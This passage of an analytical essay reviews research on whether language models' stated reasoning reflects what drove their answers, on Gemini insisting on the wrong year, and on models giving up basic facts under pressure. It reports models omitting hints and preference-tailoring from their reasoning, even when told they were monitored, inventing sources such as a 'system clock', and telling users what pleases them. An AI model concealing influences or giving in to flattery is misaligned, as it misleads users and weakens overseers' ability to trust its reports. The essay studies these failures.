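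*Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a post about Anthropic's 2025 study, reports that when the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*, the rates fell to 20 and 29 per cent on potentially harmful prompts. The post warns that the models did not need to reason in writing to answer these questions, so their written reasoning might be more complete on tasks that require it.

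Newer results vary widely. In *Lie to Me*, Richard Young (2026) gave 12 models whose weights anyone can download 498 questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint influenced an answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged it in anywhere from 39.7 per cent of cases, for Seed-1.6-Flash, to 89.9 per cent, for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These figures depend on how the answers are classified. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

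It also matters where researchers look for the admission. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that a misleading hint had influenced:

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Only in its reasoning | 55.4% |
| In both its reasoning and its answer | 32.3% |
| Only in its answer | 0.5% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would therefore have missed the hint in about two thirds of these cases.

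Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) used a stricter standard in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They asked 15 open-weight models questions, such as how a county should vote on resettling refugees, and included information about the user's preferences, such as that the user was conservative. If the answer followed the preference, they checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, not just whether it mentioned the preference.

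Every model stated this decision less often when it had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when it received a summary. Every model also stated it less often when the information came from a tool, such as a search of the user's files, than when it came in the user's message. The second gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed it by at most 7 points. In a separate test, all 11 models tested identified the preference correctly more than 80 per cent of the time, so they could evidently read the material. But an answer can match a preference for other reasons, so a missing statement does not always mean that a model left out an influence.

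Models may also be able to recognise faults in their reasoning that they did not mention at the time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) showed models their earlier reasoning in a new conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged an illogical step in all 13 answers where people had confirmed one. But it also flagged one in 40 of the other 56 answers, so this is weak evidence that it knew where it had gone wrong. Finding mistakes in a written argument also doesn't require self-knowledge, because anyone can look for them.

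### Compared with choice blindness

In the choice-blindness experiments, people explained why they had chosen a photograph they had actually rejected. The model experiments are similar in some ways, but differ in what the researchers concealed and what the speaker could have known.

| Case | What the researchers concealed | What the speaker claimed | What access the speaker had |
|---|---|---|---|
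| Choice blindness | They had swapped the photographs | Reasons for choosing this face | A memory of the original choice, often a weak one |
| The sum | Nothing | To have carried the 1 | Perhaps some traces of the calculation, but no known ability to describe them |
| The inserted word, with a planted pattern | They had written the word and altered the model's earlier activity | To have meant the word | A record of its earlier activity, which was misleading |
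| The hint | Nothing | Reasons that left out the hint | The hint itself, still in the prompt |

The inserted-word experiment most resembles choice blindness, and the version without a planted pattern is the closest match. In that version, Opus 4.1 typically disowned the word, whereas people in the original choice blindness experiment missed most of the swapped photographs. This doesn't show that the model knows itself better than people do, because "bread" is a much more obvious mismatch than one stranger's face in place of another's. To reproduce the planted version in people, researchers would have to alter a person's memory of choosing as well as swap the photograph.

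It was reasonable for the model to accept the word after the researchers had planted the pattern, just as it is reasonable for a person to accept the wrong photograph from an experimenter they trust. But the model's invention of a short story to explain the word was not reasonable.

Failing to mention a hint is a different kind of failure. Most of the models that left the hint out of the answer had acknowledged it in their reasoning, so they had the information. They resemble the participants in Tübingen who noticed the swaps, kept quiet and gave reasons anyway. Leaving out a hint will mislead a reader who takes the stated reasons to be complete, but it is not the same as making a false claim about oneself.

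### What kind of mistake it was

Haiku's explanation of the sum could be an irrational belief about itself, but we have very little evidence that Haiku believed it. Lindsey and colleagues report one short reply, and they don't say whether Haiku gave the same account when they worded the question differently, or whether it would have bet on having carried the 1. If Haiku did believe its explanation, the belief wasn't foolish, because most people who add 36 and 59 on paper carry the 1, and someone with no access to the calculation could sensibly guess that it went the usual way. The fault would be presenting a guess as a report, as the shopper did when she explained her choice of stockings.

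Haiku's false account could instead be a mistaken report of something it was able to report correctly. The inserted-word experiment shows that later answers can depend on earlier activity. A variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to refuse less also detected planted thoughts significantly more often than it claimed to detect one when none had been planted. But describing two parallel routes is much harder than noticing one unusual word, which even Opus 4.1 managed only a fifth of the time. Nothing suggests that Haiku could have described its method. It could, though, have written that it didn't know how it had got the answer but that carrying the 1 was a standard method.

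The best explanation is that Haiku repeated how people explain sums. Its training text must contain many similar explanations, and it could learn to predict that text well without describing its own method. The question was also ambiguous, because in a classroom "how did you get that?" is often a request for a method that leads to the answer. A teacher who knows by heart that 7 times 8 is 56 may still explain it by adding sevens. Haiku's reply was a good demonstration of how to add 36 and 59, and was false only as an account of what Haiku had done.

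*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* requires a self-report to be grounded as well as accurate. A report is grounded if it would change if the state it describes were different. For example, a model that says it is a language model is correct, but it may say so only because its developers trained it to. Similarly, Haiku's explanation might have been ungrounded even if it really had carried the 1. Researchers could test this by suppressing the last-digit route and asking Haiku again how it got its answer. They could also ask it how a stranger had added the same two numbers. If it described carrying the 1 every time, they could conclude that it was describing how people add without drawing on its own computation.

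## Models that reject today's date, and models talked out of basic facts

Haiku gave a false account of one sum, and nobody challenged the account. A false statement resembles a delusion only if the speaker maintains it despite good evidence against it, so the comparison depends on how models respond when people try to change their answers.

### A file dated 2025

In April 2025, a user was working on a script with Google's Gemini 2.5. The script's output contained correct dates from 2025, but Gemini described them as "far in the future" in the reasoning it wrote before answering, and attributed them to an incorrect clock on the user's computer. The user posted the exchange on Google's developer forum as *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025).

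When the user told it that the date was 3 April 2025, Gemini compared this with its own information, which gave April 2024. It allowed for the possibility that the user was in a time zone where it was already 4 April, but that could not explain a whole year. It then listed four explanations for the user's statement:

- a typing error, which it rated most likely
- a sincere mistake about the year
- a test of whether it knew the date
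- a computer clock set to the wrong year

The list did not include the possibility that the user was right. Gemini replied that according to its "internal system clock" it was 3 April 2024. Another person on the forum pointed out that language models have no such clock. Gemini supported a false date with an invented source, much as FD supported her claim that she was pointing by saying she could see her hand.

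The rest of the model's reasoning follows if we accept its belief that the year is 2024. If it were 2024, a file dated 2025 would probably come from a computer with the wrong date, and a person who said it was 2025 would be mistaken or joking. JK reasoned the same way when she kept her belief that she was dead and made an exception to the rule that the dead have no heartbeat.

Another user shared a picture from his security camera, and Gemini responded that the year on it was wrong. He played along and eventually persuaded it that he was sending information from 2025 while it was still in April 2024. Gemini then accepted his evidence, but it kept its belief that the year was 2024 by giving up the assumption that nobody can send messages into the past.

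A model that rejects today's date starts from a wrong assumption about what the date is. A model's training data ends months before the public can use it, so a model that took this into account would expect the date to be later than anything in its training text. It would be unsure how much later, and would have good reason to accept the date from a user.

Bayes' theorem gives a rough measure of how extreme Gemini's assumption was. Suppose that people who state the year get it wrong by one year once in 1,000 times. Being told that it is 2025 should then multiply the odds that it is 2025 by about 1,000. Gemini still rated a typing error as more likely, so on this figure its starting odds in favour of 2024 must have been more than 1,000 to 1. Its training text could not justify such odds, because text from 2024 is evidence that 2024 has begun, but not that it is still going on.

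### Whether a search result overturns the assumption

If Gemini's belief about the year was an ordinary prior, enough evidence should change it, but if it was a hinge, no evidence would. Letting Gemini search the web is one way to test this.

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried out Gemini 3 a day before its release, and it insisted that the year was 2024, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). When he said it was 2025, it accused him of trying to trick it. He showed it news articles, images and screenshots of search results, but it called them fabricated and pointed out supposed signs that an AI had made them. Karpathy had forgotten to switch on its search tool. Once he did, it looked up the headlines, accepted the date and apologised for doubting him.

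This evidence is fairly weak, because it comes from a trade-news site, Storyboard18, summarising Karpathy's posts about a single conversation. If the report is accurate, the year was not a hinge for Gemini 3, since it accepted evidence it had found itself, although it rejected similar evidence from the user. Some distrust was reasonable, since a user can fake a screenshot more easily than a whole set of search results. But it was unreasonable to consider an elaborate forgery more likely than the passing of a year, and Gemini invented the signs of forgery it claimed to find in genuine articles.

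Even with search, a model may doubt that current events are real. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) examines Gemini 3's reasoning when it was asked about current events in February 2026 with search available. When asked who led the US Department of War, Gemini correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning described the search results as a sign of "alternate reality or satire". For another question, it concluded that the results were "almost certainly simulated" and that somebody was testing it, then planned to answer as though the results were real. The paper reports that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end.

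This looks like double bookkeeping in reverse. The man who bought an ice cream stated his delusion but acted on the ordinary view of the world, whereas Gemini stated the ordinary view and kept the strange one in its reasoning. Its correct answers do not prove that the search results had changed its assumption about the year, because a model that was certain it was 2024 could give the same answers if it thought it was being tested.

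However, Gemini reasoned too tentatively to be treating the year as certain. When asked about the most surprising events of 2026, it called its view of the year a "current hypothesis". It considered that the clock might be wrong, that the question might be a request for predictions, and that it might be "a future model with future data", which was close to the truth. Nobody treats a hinge as one hypothesis among several, so the assumption about the year seems to have been an ordinary prior, but one so strong that Gemini sometimes explained away good evidence. This conclusion is uncertain because models' written reasoning can leave out what influenced an answer.

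One reader of the post wondered whether Gemini's suspicion was a side effect of protecting it against prompt injection, an attack that uses instructions hidden in material a model reads. Goldman (2025) reported in *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout* that Google claimed Gemini 3 was more resistant to such attacks. The reader's explanation is plausible because these attacks often involve false claims about the model's situation, but it is only a guess.

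A wrong answer about the date can be a slip rather than the result of a fixed assumption. In January 2026, Futurism's *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (2026) reported that Google's automatic search summaries denied that 2027 was next year, while correctly stating that the current year was 2026. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also began by saying no, but both corrected themselves within the same reply instead of defending the mistake.

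### Five facts under pressure

Gemini kept to the wrong year despite good evidence, even though the year is a fact that changes. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) looked for the opposite fault by testing whether models would give up basic facts when people pressed them without offering any evidence against those facts.

By a core belief they mean one on which many other beliefs depend. This is different from being certain. I may be quite certain what I had for breakfast, but little else would change if I turned out to be wrong. They chose five propositions:

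- 2 + 2 = 4.
- The Earth is not flat.
- The theory of evolution is true.
- The Apollo Moon landing was real.
- Madrid is the capital of Spain.

They regard the first as a hinge in the strict sense because all counting and measuring depend on it. Madrid is the least central of the five.

Each conversation began with a false statement, such as that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, and the model rejected it. The researchers then pressured the model by questioning whether a language model can know anything, appealing to friendship and trust, using its earlier concessions against it, and criticising the way it argued. They never offered evidence about Spain, the Moon or arithmetic.

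A model "capitulated" if it endorsed the false statement or openly suspended judgement about the true one. It did not capitulate if it admitted uncertainty but still affirmed the fact, or if it presented its answer as hypothetical. The researchers held five separate conversations with each model about each proposition, and counted the model as capitulating on that proposition if it did so in any of the five.

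They tested eight models available in October 2025, and then eight successors in February 2026.

| Company | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek Chat, DeepSeek Reasoner (V2) | DeepSeek Chat, DeepSeek Reasoner (V3) |

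All eight of the earlier models first called the false claims "absolutely incorrect" or "fundamentally wrong" and gave evidence against them. Appeals to friendship and trust were enough to get all eight to agree with the claims, usually within three to eight turns.

Some of the later models resisted those appeals. They pointed out the contradiction the researchers were trying to create, rejected its premise, and kept to the fact even when the user threatened to end the conversation. But all eight eventually gave way under longer, more philosophical pressure. Typically, a model first conceded a general point about the limits of its knowledge, then applied that point to the particular fact, and finally abandoned the fact. The most resistant models gave way only after the researchers began to criticise the way the models were arguing.

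### What giving way shows

A general doubt about whether a model can know anything applies equally to every claim, including the claim that the Earth is flat. If the doubt were justified, it would be a reason to suspend judgement about the Earth's shape, but not to say that the Earth is flat. The models that endorsed a false claim therefore made a worse mistake than those that suspended judgement. Sokol and colleagues acknowledge that the two outcomes differ in significance, but do not report in their results how often each occurred.

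The models did not even need to suspend judgement. The philosopher G. E. Moore held that he was more certain of ordinary facts, such as that he was holding a pencil, than of any premise in a sceptic's argument, so he could reject the argument without knowing which premise was false. A model could likewise have said that it had no answer to the objection but that 2 + 2 is still 4. Sokol and colleagues report that none of the models did this when they capitulated. The models kept a fact only as long as they could rebut the latest objection.

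Sokol and colleagues conclude only that models did not always protect these five commitments in these conversations. They give several reasons for not going further:

- They did not put people through the same conversations, so they have not shown that people would do better.
- Counting one capitulation in five conversations shows that it can happen, not how often.
- They tested one proposition in each subject, only in English, and did not compare core facts with trivial ones. The models may still protect core facts better than trivial ones.
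- A model may have been accommodating the user or playing along without saying so.

The paper also gives two inconsistent accounts of its procedure. In one, the researchers adapt their challenges to the model's replies and stop once it gives in. In the other, every model faces the same 20 challenges in the same order. This makes it hard to compare how long different models held out, but it does not affect the finding that they gave in.

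The possibility that models were playing along matters most for the question of rationality. If a model says the Earth is flat only because the user wants it to, its answer is insincere or obliging, but no belief has changed. An informal experiment in *When Models Know Better* suggests that this can happen. Gemini received three false premises written in an academic style, one of them about a circle with four corners, and developed all three, inventing terminology and equations. When asked direct questions later in the same session, it answered correctly on all three subjects and described its earlier text as compliance with a counterfactual framework.

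This was one person's test of one model, and Gemini might have described its earlier text that way just because the new questions prompted it to. The academic framing also made pretence more natural than in Sokol and colleagues' conversations, where the researchers explicitly asked the models not to treat the claim as hypothetical. Smolin and Wilder's method would give better evidence. If a model that has just said the Earth is flat still refuses to bet on it, or plans a flight as though the Earth were round, it has probably changed only what it says.

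### Confident wrong answers

Some AI researchers have used the word "delusion" for a different kind of error. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, apply it to false answers in which a model has unusually high confidence. They measured confidence in three main ways:

- the probability that the model gave to the words of its answer
- how often it gave the same answer when they repeated the question
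- how confident it said it was

For each measure of confidence, a wrong answer counted as a delusion if the model was more confident in it than it was, on average, in its correct answers to the same set of questions. The table gives the results for TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, as percentages of all the questions. For stated confidence, it uses the version in which the model gave its answer and confidence level together.

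| Model | All wrong answers | "Delusions" by word probability | By consistency | By stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 46.1 | 14.6 | 7.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.8 | 8.3 | 12.8 | 31.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 24.7 | 5.8 | 10.4 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.4 | 5.6 | 9.2 | 6.7 |

Confident errors were common, but the rate depended heavily on how confidence was measured. More than nine in ten of Mistral's errors were delusions by stated confidence, but only about one in six were by consistency. Mistral's stated confidence was evidently a poor guide to whether it was right. The threshold is also fairly low, because it is the average confidence of a model's correct answers, and many of those answers must fall below it. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and most are far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots, so the rates may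 not apply to current models.

Xu and colleagues tested how well these confident errors, or delusions, resisted correction. When they told Llama 3.1 8B that it could say "I don't know", it did so for 4 per cent of the questions it had answered with delusions and 19 per cent of those it had answered with other errors. The most cautious instructions raised these figures to 40 and 70 per cent. When they showed models their earlier answers and asked them to reconsider, the models repeated delusions more often than other errors.

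They also trained Llama to say "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong. When half the training examples had this answer, Llama declined 73 per cent of the questions that had produced delusions and 91 per cent of those that had produced other errors. But it also declined 57 per cent of all the questions, although it had originally got only 29 per cent wrong, so it must have been refusing many that it could answer.

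Xu and colleagues take these results to show that confident errors resemble psychiatric delusions. However, a more confident speaker should be less ready to say "I don't know" and less likely to change an answer when merely asked to check it. Neither test gave the model any evidence that it was wrong, so keeping the answer was not a failure to respond to evidence.

Another of their experiments did supply evidence, giving the models 20 relevant passages with each question. Llama's delusions fell by 65 per cent and its other errors by 68 per cent. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 68 and 69 per cent, and Mistral's delusions fell further than its other errors. Overall, relevant evidence corrected confident errors about as well as hesitant ones, which we would not expect of a delusion. But the models saw the passages before they answered, so the experiment does not show whether they would have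 abandoned an answer they had already given.

In some cases, the confidence may even have been reasonable. When Xu and colleagues trained a model on questions about imaginary things and added false answers, it became confidently wrong more often if the false answers agreed with one another than if they varied. A person who finds the same falsehood in every book she consults will believe it firmly, and we would blame the books. But the model made some confident errors even when all the training answers were correct. For each of these errors, the training data contained an average of 27 similar questions whose answer matched the model's wrong one. The model seems to have confused questions that merely looked alike, which was a fault in how it learned. Removing the similar questions made such errors much rarer.

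### Too fixed and too easily moved

Holding on to a belief too firmly and giving it up too easily are both failures of epistemic rationality. Gemini 2.5 stuck to the old year despite good evidence that a new one had begun. If the models Sokol and colleagues tested really changed their beliefs, they gave up 2 + 2 = 4 without any evidence against it.

The same model can apparently be stubborn about what year it is and yet, under pressure, give up facts that nobody had any reason to question. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was among the models that gave up such facts in February 2026, and *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes Gemini 3 doubting real news that same month. Thezvi writes in *Gemini 3* that the model also tends to tell users what they will approve of rather than what is true.

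To be more rational, a model therefore has to distinguish evidence from mere pressure, and making it more stubborn in general would not help. Sokol and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bryan Wilie and colleagues in which even large models did little better than chance at deciding when to revise a conclusion. The models sometimes changed their answers too readily and sometimes kept them when new information required a change.

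A model that will give up any belief under enough pressure raises a further problem for Campbell's kind of rationality. JK could reason well within her framework because she held "I am dead" fixed while she adjusted her other beliefs. The model can make its statements consistent by dropping whichever belief is under attack, without holding any belief fixed. Sokol and colleagues call this "argument all the way down".

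But rationality may not require fixed hinges. The philosopher W. V. Quine compared a person's beliefs to a web, in which any belief can change but those near the centre are connected to many others. When beliefs conflict, it makes sense to give up the one whose loss would disrupt the others least. A model without hinges could be rational by this standard. The models that capitulated still did badly by it, because they gave up elementary arithmetic when they could have withdrawn a concession made a few minutes earlier.

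After giving in, a model can reason well from the false claim it has accepted. Once GPT-4o had agreed that the Earth is flat, it explained that ships fade into the haze rather than dipping below the horizon, and that the sun circles overhead like a lamp. This is much like JK's reasoning, though it is also how anyone would develop a supposition for the sake of argument. But JK was already certain before her interview, while GPT-4o took its premise from the user and would reject a flat Earth again at the start of a new conversation. GPT-4o was therefore rational, at most, within a framework that lasted for one conversation.

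The models may still have hinges that these conversations did not reveal, because hinges show more in actions than in words. A model that has just agreed to suspend judgement about 2 + 2 might still rely on arithmetic to add up a shopping bill correctly in its next reply.
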